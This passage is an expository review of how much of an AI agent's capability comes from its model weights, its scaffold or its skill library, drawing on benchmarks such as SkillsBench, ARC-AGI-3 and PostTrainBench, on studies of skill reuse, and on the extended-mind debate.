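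Other evidence points away from absorption. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a scaffold that a system had evolved while training other models. On PostTrainBench, a test of how well agents can improve a language model by further training, the unchanged scaffold raised the average score of GLM-5.2 from 30.3 to 37.2 and that of Claude Opus 4.8 from 35.7 to 42.3. The stronger model gained almost as much as the weaker one, and GLM-5.2 with the evolved scaffold scored higher than Opus 4.8 with the default one.

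### When weights can absorb a scaffold

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tested absorption directly in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*. They ran a model inside a scaffold, recorded everything it did, and trained a "student" model to reproduce those records without the scaffold.

One experiment tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on competition mathematics. The model solved about 31% of the problems alone and 43.6% with a scaffold that had it write many solutions and merge them in stages, using 85 calls per problem. A student model of the same size, trained on records of the scaffold's runs, levelled off near 36%. Adjusting more of the student's weights made little difference, but a student with 4 billion parameters closed the gap with the scaffolded model.

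Gai and colleagues also prove that some scaffolds are beyond certain models. Their example is a network of N points joined by one-way links, where the task is to decide whether any route leads from point s to point t. A simple scaffold can solve it with a search:

1. It keeps a list of the points it has reached, starting with s.
2. It takes a point from the list and asks the model whether a link leads from there to each of the others. Each question requires only looking up one entry in a table.
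3. It adds any new points to the list and repeats until it reaches t or runs out of points.

This takes at most N² questions, and the scaffold needs to store only about N bits. Without the scaffold, a model has to answer the whole question at once. A transformer, the usual design for language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token it writes. If its chain of reasoning can grow only with the logarithm of the input's length, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Deciding whether a route exists is among the hardest problems in another class, NL. Most theorists believe that NL is not contained in TC⁰. If they are right, no such model can solve every case, although it can answer each of the scaffold's questions.

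The proof does not cover models that reason at greater length. In an experiment on arithmetic problems with 20 operations, a model trained to write out 19 or 20 of the steps matched the accuracy it reached with a scaffold, while one trained on a short chain was far less accurate. So larger models and longer reasoning can each replace a scaffold, and AI companies have been providing both. The weights view seems right about what happens from one generation of models to the next. But a scaffold still adds capability to a model of fixed size and limited reasoning, even if a later model doesn't need it.

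### Who can build anything useful

Weak models' failures as builders also support the weights view, because if only good weights can produce good files, the capability may lie entirely in the weights. GPT-3.5 wrote no valid tool for three of Cai and colleagues' six tasks, mainly because its functions worked only on the examples it had seen. Voyager found far fewer items when GPT-3.5 wrote its code. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, scaffolds written by GPT-5.5 raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by 38.7 points on average, compared with 7.5 points for scaffolds written by Grok-0.1. Extra testing did not make up for a weaker builder, since the number of times a builder tested its work had almost no relation to the final score (a correlation of 0.17).

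Weaker models can also write useful tools, scaffolds and notes. GPT-3.5 wrote valid tools in every attempt for three of the tasks it was tested on. The scaffold GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself produced half the gain of the one GPT-5.5 wrote. In *WikiSkill*, notes written by a small Qwen model doubled Gemini's score.

The fact that only a strong model can write a good file also doesn't prove that the capability stays in that model's weights once the file is written. Of the 57 scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, 31 contained code that worked out some answers by fixed rules, and that code runs without further calls to the builder model. The argument for the weights is stronger for a library that has to keep growing, because the agent needs the builder model's weights for every addition.

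### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a unit that can help compare the contributions of files and weights, the *compute-equivalent gain*. It is the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement as a scaffold gives. Suppose a model scores 60% alone and 70% with a scaffold. If it would need five times the training compute to score 70% without the scaffold, the gain is 5.

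Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains from published results rather than running their own experiments. For example, a programming agent called LATS, running on GPT-3.5, beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on a coding benchmark. They put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times GPT-3.5's, so they estimated that the agent's gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than tenfold. The table below gives some of their estimates. The third column shows any extra training as a share of the original training, and the last shows the cost of running the improved system as a multiple of the cost without the improvement.

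| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, search and other tools | From 1 (translation) to more than 20 (facts, mathematics) | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| LATS | More than 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |

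The compute needed to run these methods matters, because some of them use a great deal of it in place of training compute. A large gain on one benchmark can also be limited to that benchmark, whereas extra training usually helps with many tasks. A large gain may also mean only that extra training does little for that benchmark.

For agents, the measure has a more basic problem. It works only if some larger model could do the job alone, and no language model, however large, can play Minecraft without a scaffold. Davidson and colleagues therefore give no figure for Voyager and suggest comparing agent designs with each other instead. METR's comparison of scaffolds does roughly that, though in time horizons rather than compute.

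It is hard to say how these gains have changed since 2023. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal Anthropic estimate that improvements made after initial training, including scaffolds, add a further threefold gain in efficiency each year. But the estimate covers much more than scaffolds, and nearly all the enhancements behind the published figures date from 2022 and 2023.

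A single number for a method's gain can also hide how that gain changes with training compute, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses a function of compute, f(C), instead. The paper applies this to methods for the initial training, but it would suit scaffolds too. If newer weights absorb a scaffold, its f(C) should fall towards 1 as C grows. Davidson and colleagues found the opposite for enhancements such as step-by-step reasoning, which often helped larger models more. But when they looked at step-by-step reasoning again with more recent models, the gains were smaller.

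## The view that capability belongs to the pairing of model and environment

The same skill library in *SKILL-DISCO* greatly improved the results of a small Qwen model but helped GPT-4o only a little. How much capability the library holds therefore can't be stated without specifying which model will use it. On the pairing view this is normal, because what a model and its environment each contribute depends on the other.

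Write P(m, e) for the success rate of model m in environment e, where e covers both the scaffold and the skills. If model and environment made separate contributions, the success rate would be a sum:

P(m, e) = a(m) + b(e)

On the pairing view, the gain in model m's score from replacing environment e₀ with e₁, P(m, e₁) − P(m, e₀), differs from model to model, so there is no single amount to credit to the environment and no fixed remainder to credit to the weights. If scores were instead the sum of a model term and an environment term b(e), the replacement would add the same amount, b(e₁) − b(e₀), to every model's score, and that amount would be the new environment's contribution.

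Lewontin made the same argument about genes and environments in a 1974 article. If two men lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution to the wall by counting his bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to measure their contributions by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick.

The pairing view goes further than the claim that an agent needs both a model and an environment. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness" in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, and nobody disputes this as a list of components. But a better scaffold might still add the same ten points to every model. Researchers need at least four measurements to find out whether it does.

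### The interaction effect

Take one model, two scaffolds (A and B) and one set of skills, and run every combination. Let A₀ and A₁ be the success rates in scaffold A without and with the skills, and B₀ and B₁ the same for scaffold B. The *interaction effect* is

I = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

or the gain from skills in A minus the gain from skills in B. If I is zero, the skills are worth the same in both scaffolds. The formula can also be rearranged as (A₁ − B₁) − (A₀ − B₀), which is how much further A is ahead of B once the agent has the skills. Nothing in the arithmetic tells us whether the extra points belong to the skills or to the scaffold. An analyst could split them evenly, but that would be a convention rather than a finding.

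With two models in place of the two scaffolds, the same formula tests the pairing of model and environment directly.

### How SkillsBench works

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran enough combinations to calculate both kinds of interaction. Their benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, including natural science, cybersecurity, finance and office work. They estimate that a human specialist would need at least an hour for 81 of the tasks and more than four hours for 28. Each task runs in its own isolated software environment, which holds the data, written instructions and, in half of the runs, a folder of skills. A test script hidden from the agent then checks the result and returns pass or fail, so no person or model judges the work.

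A skill that contained the answer would invalidate the comparison, so contributors wrote the skills independently of the benchmark, drawing on public repositories or their own earlier work. Automated checks rejected any task whose skills contained file names, constants or expected outputs specific to that task. The instructions never mention the skills, so the agent has to notice for itself that one might help.

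Li and colleagues tested 18 configurations, each pairing a model with a scaffold. Fifteen models ran in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold. Three of those models also ran in their developers' products: Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, GPT-5.5 in Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI. Every configuration attempted every task three times without skills and three times with them, for a total of 9,396 runs.

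Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every configuration improved. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science, but 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics and operations research. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn less about specialist scientific procedures in training, so written procedures help more in science.

The average probably overstates what skills do for work in general, since reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. It also can't support the environment view in its full form. People wrote or chose these skills, and people designed the scaffolds, so the results show that agents depend on their environment, not that agents can construct a good one. (When agents in three of the configurations wrote their own skills, they did worse than with none.)

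### The same skills in different scaffolds

Three of the models ran in two scaffolds each. The table shows their pass rates in percent and their gains in percentage points. Li and colleagues calculated the gains before rounding the pass rates.

| Model | Scaffold | Without skills | With skills | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0 | 61.2 | 18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1 | 53.1 | 11.1 |
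| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 60.8 | 24.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8 | 52.8 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8 | 66.5 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5 | 67.3 | 15.8 |

With Opus 4.7, the same skills added 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands, an interaction of about 7 points. Claude Code led OpenHands by 0.9 points without skills and by 8.1 with them. Anyone comparing the two scaffolds without skills would have concluded that the choice hardly mattered, much as METR found no significant advantage for Claude Code over a simple loop.

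The agents usually opened the skills, so a failure to find them explains little of the difference. Li and colleagues attribute it to how each scaffold presents skills, words its prompts and runs tools, but this explanation is broad because it covers most of what a scaffold does.

A good part of the 7-point interaction could be luck. Each pass rate comes from 261 attempts. If every attempt were a coin flip, the standard error would be about 3.1 points for a pass rate and about 6.2 for an interaction, which combines four pass rates. The true error on these 87 tasks should be smaller, because real agents pass some tasks nearly every time and fail others nearly every time. The interactions for Gemini 3.1 Pro (5.8 points) and GPT-5.5 (3.9) also favour the developer's own scaffold. This is slight further evidence of a real effect, though chance alone would make all three favour it one time in eight.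 GPT-5.5 also did slightly better in OpenHands than in Codex both with and without skills, and skills mainly made up for its weaker start in Codex.

### The same skills with different models

The evidence is much stronger when the scaffold stays the same and the model changes. Across the 15 models in OpenHands, the gain from skills ranged from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1. Luck is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 21 points, even between the highest and lowest of 15 results.

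Skills reverse the ranking of some pairs of models. Without skills, Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 41.1% of the time and GLM 5.1 passed 32.7%. With skills, Gemini passed 48.2% of the time and GLM passed 58.4%.

This matters because many interactions depend on how researchers measure the gain. A rise from 50% to 55% and a rise from 90% to 95% are equal in percentage points, so a researcher who compares points finds no interaction. But the first rise removes a tenth of the failures and the second removes half, so a researcher who compares the share of failures removed finds a large one. A reversal remains on any scale that counts higher pass rates as better. We therefore cannot say which of these two models is more capable at the SkillsBench tasks without specifying the skills.

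A result about a model in one environment can easily be mistaken for a result about the model itself. In OpenHands, the three Claude models gained between 8.4 and 13.6 points, less than the average, although the skills follow a format that Anthropic invented. But Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code. If that difference is more than luck, the smaller gains come from pairing Claude with OpenHands and don't show that Claude models use skills poorly in general.

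The averages still have some use. Every model gained something, so a developer with a new model can reasonably expect curated skills to help. The models' rankings also held at the extremes, with GPT-5.5 having the highest pass rate in OpenHands both with and without skills, and Flash Lite the lowest. But the average gain of 16.6 points doesn't measure capability stored in the files, because gains from the same files ranged from 4 to 26 points.

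### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

A much larger effect comes from a test in which the scaffolds differed mainly in what they let the model remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Agents are scored partly on how few actions they need compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds. The first, the Standard harness, carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The second, the Provider Adapter harness, also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which shortens a long conversation into a summary.

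ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. Those two runs also used different settings for how much the model reasons, so comparisons within each row below are fairer.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
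| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

With the same model, the adapter adds between 36 and 80 points, depending on the reasoning effort setting. That setting matters a great deal in the Standard harness and hardly at all in the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points more with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. Part of this interaction comes from the test, because a model that scores 98% has almost no room to improve with more reasoning, and harder games might have shown a difference. At maximum effort, the adapter run cost $17,332 and the Standard run cost $26,098, so extra spending doesn't explain the adapter's higher scores.

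OpenAI had already complained about the official scaffold in July. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company describes what happened to an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

1. After each action, the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes on them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn.
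2. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold dropped the oldest messages, so the model lost its early moves as well.

When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, as it does in its own products and in training, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize later found an effect in the same direction in its own runs with Astra.

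According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison between companies fair. It now publishes scores from both scaffolds. A defender of the weights view could again say that the better scaffold only uncovered a hidden ability, since the reasoning it preserved came from Astra's weights. This explains well why the adapter helped, but it treats one way of running the model as the true measure. The adapter and the Standard harness both have rules about what the model gets to see again, so neither shows "the model by itself", and a model without any such rules couldn't play the games at all.

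The argument over how much credit belongs to the model and how much to the scaffold became practical when news coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web noted in a correction to its own coverage that Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. The 92-point gap can be correctly divided in more than one way, depending on whether the model or the scaffold is changed first. Switching from Sol to Astra within the Standard harness adds 54.9 points, and then switching scaffolds adds another 37.2. If the scaffold is changed first and Sol gains 25 points, as it did in OpenAI's test on the public games, the scaffold accounts for 25 points and the model for 67.

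Later rankings have the same problem. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, including 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6's score was 99.95%, far above anything Astra reached in the Standard harness, so at least that score seems to come from a model in a favourable scaffold.

People designed both of these scaffolds, as they did in SkillsBench, but Astra wrote some of what they preserved. In its notes, Astra invented a compact notation for each game's state and its own plans. ARC Prize also ran it in another scaffold, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to navigate the maze, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and a script that checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize says such results should count as the joint performance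 of the model and its tools.

### Thirty-five releases of one scaffold

Changing the scaffold can also make very little difference to what an agent achieves. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and ran 35 consecutive releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent, on 50 real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The share of bugs solved did not improve statistically significantly from the earliest release to the latest. Some early releases did better than later ones, and later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls.

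When an agent gets worse after an update, the cause may be a change to its scaffold, though users usually blame the model. The five coding agents that Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed had between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, so the scaffold may change many times between one model and the next. Changes to the code that communicates with the model or manages its context were the most likely to accompany a decline. Changes to security features were mostly harmless. Every decline that the researchers document in detail got past the project's automated checks, which test whether the software works, not how well the agent does its job.

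Months of work on the scaffold produced no clear improvement in the number of bugs solved, which favours the weights view, but the scaffold had a large effect on cost. Averages over many releases may also hide changes that cancel out, since releases with many new features tended to solve more bugs (a correlation of 0.438) but used more tokens. With only 50 tasks, chance can move a single release's score by about 7 points, so it is hard to tell one release from the next, although a steady rise over 35 releases would be easier to see.

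Without a second model, the experiment can't measure an interaction between model and scaffold. Another model might have solved more bugs with the later releases, or fewer. Successive versions of one product are also probably much more alike than Claude Code and OpenHands are, so a small effect from changing versions is compatible with a larger one from switching products.

### Otto's notebook

So far the pairing view has been a claim about scores, but philosophers have defended a bolder version in which some of the things a thinker relies on are literally part of the thinker. Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed it in a 1998 article, "The Extended Mind". One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the button press, while turning it mentally takes about a second. Good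 players turn the shape on the screen to find out whether it fits. Clark and Chalmers argue that a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head should also count when it happens outside.

In their best-known case, two people want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in his notebook and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They limit this claim to sources like the notebook, which Otto always has with him, can consult easily and trusts without checking. They are less sure whether he must also have accepted the information at some point in the past and written it down for that reason.

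A skill library resembles the notebook in some ways. The agent has the list of skills in its context window from the start and can open any of them. Whether it trusts them automatically varies by agent. The doubtful condition would separate skills that an agent wrote and tested from skills that people or other models supplied. Under that condition, there is a stronger case for counting Voyager's library as part of Voyager than for counting the SkillsBench folders as part of Opus 4.7.

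Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, two philosophers who reject the extended mind, reply that causal dependence doesn't make one thing part of another. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room's temperature changes, but the bending happens only in the strip. They say that Otto's notebook likewise affects his thinking without being part of it. By the same reasoning, the fact that Opus 4.7 does better in Claude Code doesn't make Claude Code part of the agent. The model also depends on the data centre's electricity supply and on every website it consults, and no one counts those as parts of the agent.

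Clark replies that his argument never rested on dependence alone. Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind because it plays the role of memory, which the electricity supply does not. It is harder to say whether a stored skill plays the same role as knowledge in the weights. The weights affect every word a model produces, whereas the agent has to read a skill's instructions as it would any other document. Critics make much the same objection about Otto, who has to look at his notebook to learn what it says.

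The SkillsBench and ARC-AGI-3 results show that the effect of an environment depends on the model and on how it runs. This interaction can't settle whether the model and its environment form one agent, which is a stronger claim. Fertilizer may help a crop more in a wet year than in a dry one, but that doesn't make the fertilizer and the rain parts of a single thing.

The weaker claim survives the objection from Adams and Aizawa. Changing a lock can stop a key from opening a door without changing the key. The lock isn't part of the key, but nobody can tell what the key opens by examining the key alone. Similarly, Opus 4.7 can pass 61.2% of the time in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands whether or not Claude Code is part of the agent.

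## Whether agents reuse the skills they store

The environment view requires agents to reuse the skills they store, since a skill has no effect until an agent retrieves it. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two systems that solve mathematics problems and found almost no reuse in either, although both had been reported to be more accurate than methods without a library.

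### What counts as reuse

Higher accuracy doesn't show that an agent uses its library, because a system with a library usually differs from its comparison in other ways. It may make more attempts, get more feedback or work from different prompts. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues add that accuracy can mislead in both directions, since a weak model may fail with an excellent library and a strong one can ignore a useless library and work everything out itself. So they searched the solutions for the stored items. Reuse can take several forms:

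- *Verbatim reuse*: a later solution contains the stored item word for word, or calls the stored function.
- *Reuse by name*: a later solution contains the item's name, though the content may have changed.
- *Indirect reuse*: the model adapts the item as an example, as GPT-4 could do with Voyager's function for smelting exactly five pieces of iron.

The first solution that contains an item counts as use rather than reuse, so an item with n reuses appears in n + 1 solutions. An agent that splits each problem into parts and writes a function for each part may use every function only once and never build up a library.

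Counting reuse by name allows for harmless edits, such as a new comment, but it can also overcount. In one proof, a model gave the name of a stored result about (a + b)² to a different result about (a − b)(a + c).

### LEGO-Prover and TroVE

LEGO-Prover turns proofs written in English into formal proofs that the program Isabelle can check. One process, the prover, attempts the problems using lemmas (small proven results) from its library. A second process, the evolver, proves new lemmas and rewrites old ones to make them more widely useful.

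LEGO-Prover produced more than 20,000 lemmas over four sets of runs. The released logs cover only the final attempts on problems it solved, in which the prover received 1,233 lemmas, about 6% of the total. One of these appeared verbatim in two solutions. Matching lemmas by name instead raises that count to six, and none appeared in three solutions. The logs don't show what the evolver did with old lemmas, so some may have been reused there.

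TroVE writes Python programs to answer questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. For each question, CodeLlama-7B, a small open model, writes five programs without the library, five that create a new helper function and five that try to use a stored one. TroVE then takes the most common answer. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran it on 3,201 questions, it kept 15 functions, but correct solutions reused only two of them, a test for prime numbers (twice) and a test for perfect squares (once). TroVE's developers had reported 20% accuracy with the library and 12% without it. That difference is about 256 questions, far more than three direct reuses can explain.

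Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected two other causes, self-correction in LEGO-Prover and majority voting in TroVE. When Isabelle rejects a lemma, LEGO-Prover adds it to a list of requests and the evolver tries again, which can help with the current problem even if no other problem needs the lemma. In TroVE, a vote among 15 programs often beats a single program because wrong answers tend to differ from one another while correct ones agree.

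They tested each explanation with an ablation. For LEGO-Prover, they gave every problem its own library and request list, so the system could still correct itself but could not share anything between problems. This version solved one problem fewer than the full system in each of two trials. But the trials covered only 12 problems, so one problem is 8 percentage points, and a library built from so few problems has little chance to accumulate anything useful. The result is compatible with sharing lemmas having no benefit or a fairly large one.

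The TroVE ablation is stronger evidence. The researchers removed the programs that use the library and kept the total at 15 programs. Over five trials on four of the seven subjects, accuracy rose in three subjects, significantly in two. In number theory it rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. It fell slightly in geometry, where the library contained only lines that load standard Python packages.

Neither result shows that language models can't build a reusable library. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues looked through the MATH questions and tentatively concluded that they are too varied for stored functions to be much help, and that standard packages already contain most of what the questions have in common. Python's main algebra package, for instance, has a test for prime numbers.

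### The cost of a library

Building a library also takes computing, so a fair comparison gives the same amount to the system without one. Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for TroVE in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*. When they let the method without a library generate 15 programs per question, its accuracy was 24%, twice the 12% that TroVE's developers had reported for it. TroVE reached 22%, or 25% after they corrected an error in how it counted votes. The one-point advantage was not statistically significant. They conclude that TroVE had gained mainly from making more attempts.

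LEGO-Prover's developers had reported that it solved 45.5% of the problems in a standard test set, against 38.5% for Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method without a library. Both methods had the same number of attempts, but *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) points out that each LEGO-Prover attempt uses much more computing, partly because the evolver runs alongside the prover. The paper uses price as a stand-in for computing and estimates that a LEGO-Prover attempt costs about 6 times as much with GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, and 14 times as much with o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length. At the 6-fold ratio, 100 attempts with Draft-Sketch-Prove cost the same as about 17 with LEGO-Prover. The table shows the percentage of problems each method solved, averaged over three runs.

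| Model and share of the test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o, 10% | 25.0 | 29.2 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o, 5% | 25.0 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |
| o3-mini, 5% | 19.4 | 36.1 | 19.4 |

LEGO-Prover beats Draft-Sketch-Prove in every row except the first when both get the same number of attempts, but it is never more than a point ahead when both cost the same. A library might need more time to become useful, so the researchers also let Draft-Sketch-Prove run until it had cost about as much as LEGO-Prover's full run. Draft-Sketch-Prove stayed level with LEGO-Prover when both used GPT-4o, and well ahead when both used GPT-4o-mini. The researchers could not afford this test with o3-mini, and the results for the two more expensive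 models come from small samples of problems.

The follow-up also recounted reuse and found that GPT-4o-mini had copied a retrieved lemma into 13 of its 189 successful proofs. The model could therefore use the library, but no model copied the same lemma into two proofs. The only reuse by name was in a faulty step, which LEGO-Prover's error-correcting rules then replaced.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues looked for indirect reuse by measuring how closely each lemma matched each proof. They counted the fewest words in the lemma that must be deleted or replaced for the rest to appear in the proof in the same order, with any amount of other text in between, and divided that count by the lemma's length in words. The score is 0 when the whole lemma matches and 1 when none of it does. Lemmas that the prover had received matched the proofs more closely than lemmas it had not, which suggests that it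 used them as examples. But when the researchers required a close match with two different proofs, the received lemmas did no better than the others. The lemmas seem to have been too specific to help with a second problem.

Similarly, DynaSaur's developers reported that the agent, which writes its own functions, achieved record results on GAIA, a test for general assistants, but with little direct reuse of those functions. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggest that extra computing may explain the high scores here too, since the comparison gave every agent 20 steps without counting how much computing each step used.

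### Tasks that repeat

Agents reuse stored skills much more when their tasks share a structure. *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) uses 126 repetitive tasks, such as analysing the histories of several code repositories or writing entries on several breeds of dog. The agent can save a working sequence of tool calls as a function and run it again with other inputs. Saving and running are separate commands, so the researchers can count both. Each saved skill ran 3.2 to 4.8 times on average, depending on the model, and GPT-5.2 needed 79% fewer tokens per task.

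Much of the repetition in these counts is inside single tasks, so they are less at odds with LEGO-Prover's than they look. Each task covers three to five items, 3.7 on average. An agent that saved a skill, ran it once on every item in a task and never used it again would have a count of about 3.7, even though this is not reuse by the definition used for LEGO-Prover.

Chen and colleagues separately tested reuse across tasks by giving agents fixed skills from easy tasks to use on harder tasks in the same family. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 19% fewer tokens and Gemini 3 Pro 41% fewer, and nearly every call to a skill ran without error. So these skills carry over, at least to larger versions of the same job. Models could also use skills written by other models, but the effect depended heavily on which model wrote them. Claude's skills cut token use by at least 54% for all four models tested, while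 those from MiniMax-M2.1 sometimes raised it by nearly half.

Reuse worked less well when skills called other skills, which is what made Voyager's library seem to compound. When Chen and colleagues allowed this, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 90% to 79%. In one failure, a basic skill returned a blank for a dog breed with no recorded temperament, which crashed the skill that called it and then the skill that called that one.

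*SkillFlow* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured reuse across tasks more directly. Its 166 tasks fall into 20 families, each with a shared workflow but different subjects. The agent starts each family with an empty library and may add, change or delete skills after every task. The share of tasks in which it read or called a stored skill ranged from 12% for Qwen-Coder-Next to 85% for GPT-5.3 Codex. The highest possible share is 88%, because the first task in each family has no stored skills to draw on. Codex read or called a skill in 141 of the other 146 tasks, yet it completed fewer tasks than it did without a library.

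Web agents also reuse their skills often. *SkillAny* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 called a retrieved skill in 31% of its steps on GitLab, a site for software projects, and in 56% on a shopping site. Skills probably did a larger share of the work than that, because the averages include early tasks, when the library was empty, and a call counts as one step even if it performs several clicks.

The agents in *SEAR* are closer to long-running coding agents, since they write one robot-control program after another and inherit earlier files. In the first half of the RoboLab tasks, Claude Opus imported 202 different skills 660 times, while the other models reused 26 to 126 skills. The most-used tenth of skills accounted for 40% to 68% of all uses, and the final programs imported only 16% to 21% of the skill files available to them.

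*SEAR* also found signs of indirect reuse that counting imports would miss. When Opus had a library, 83% to 93% of the programs it wrote contained names that came from inherited notes and did not appear in matching programs written without a library. These names show that the notes influenced the programs, but not whether the programs were better as a result.

### Similar tasks and larger libraries

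Reuse probably rises with task similarity. It was close to zero on varied mathematics problems and common among tasks that shared a workflow. But the studies also used different models and measures, and opening a skill file is a much weaker test of reuse than copying a lemma into a finished proof.

Comparisons within individual studies support the same conclusion, though less clearly. When *SEAR*'s agents moved to a different simulator and robot, Opus imported only 12 different skills, mostly for basic motor control and gripping. GPT-5.6 Sol made three imports, and two other models made none. In *SkillCraft*, Claude used 76% fewer tokens on hard tasks when it repeated them with skills stored from those same tasks, and 19% fewer when the skills came from easy tasks. Gemini's reduction was about the same in both cases (42% and 41%).

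Larger libraries don't seem to bring more reuse. LEGO-Prover had 20,000 lemmas and reused almost none. In SkillFlow, Codex wrote about one skill per family and used it constantly, while Qwen-Coder-Next wrote more than five and rarely opened them. Across the 11 models in Zhao and colleagues' results, the number of skills and the share of tasks that used one have a correlation of about −0.5, though with so few models this could be chance. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that GPT-4o built a larger library than GPT-5.3-Codex but called its skills less often.

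An agent that fails to recognize a suitable skill will often write another one, so low reuse makes the library grow. The link between large libraries and low reuse therefore doesn't mean that size itself discourages reuse. By contrast, the agent in *LAGO* (2026) took a procedure from its library 276 times over 150 tasks and wrote a new one 51 times. Its library shrank from 123 procedures to 86, mainly because the system merged duplicates.

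Training can change how an agent uses its library. In *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025), the untrained model wrote more skills than the trained one but used fewer of them. *Skill1* (2026) reports that without training in how to choose and write skills, an agent relied heavily on a few popular ones. So some of the ability to benefit from a library is in the weights, as the pairing view predicts.

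### What a sound test of reuse needs

A test of reuse needs tasks that give the agent something to reuse. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) suggest generating artificial tasks from a known library, so that researchers know in advance which functions could help and how often. With real tasks, it is hard to establish which skills could be reused. Guan and colleagues estimate that 69.5% of eligible tasks in their sequences need a core skill that an earlier task also needed. But when they used a second method to decide which skills were equivalent, the two methods agreed on only 18% of the skill pairs that either had matched.

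The researchers should then record which stored items appear in which later tasks, and count repeated calls within a single task separately. They should also record whether the agent followed a skill after opening it. *Skill-Use* (2026) tests this for skills that people wrote. It gives the agent tasks with tempting shortcuts that the skill forbids, then checks the agent's actions against the skill's procedure.

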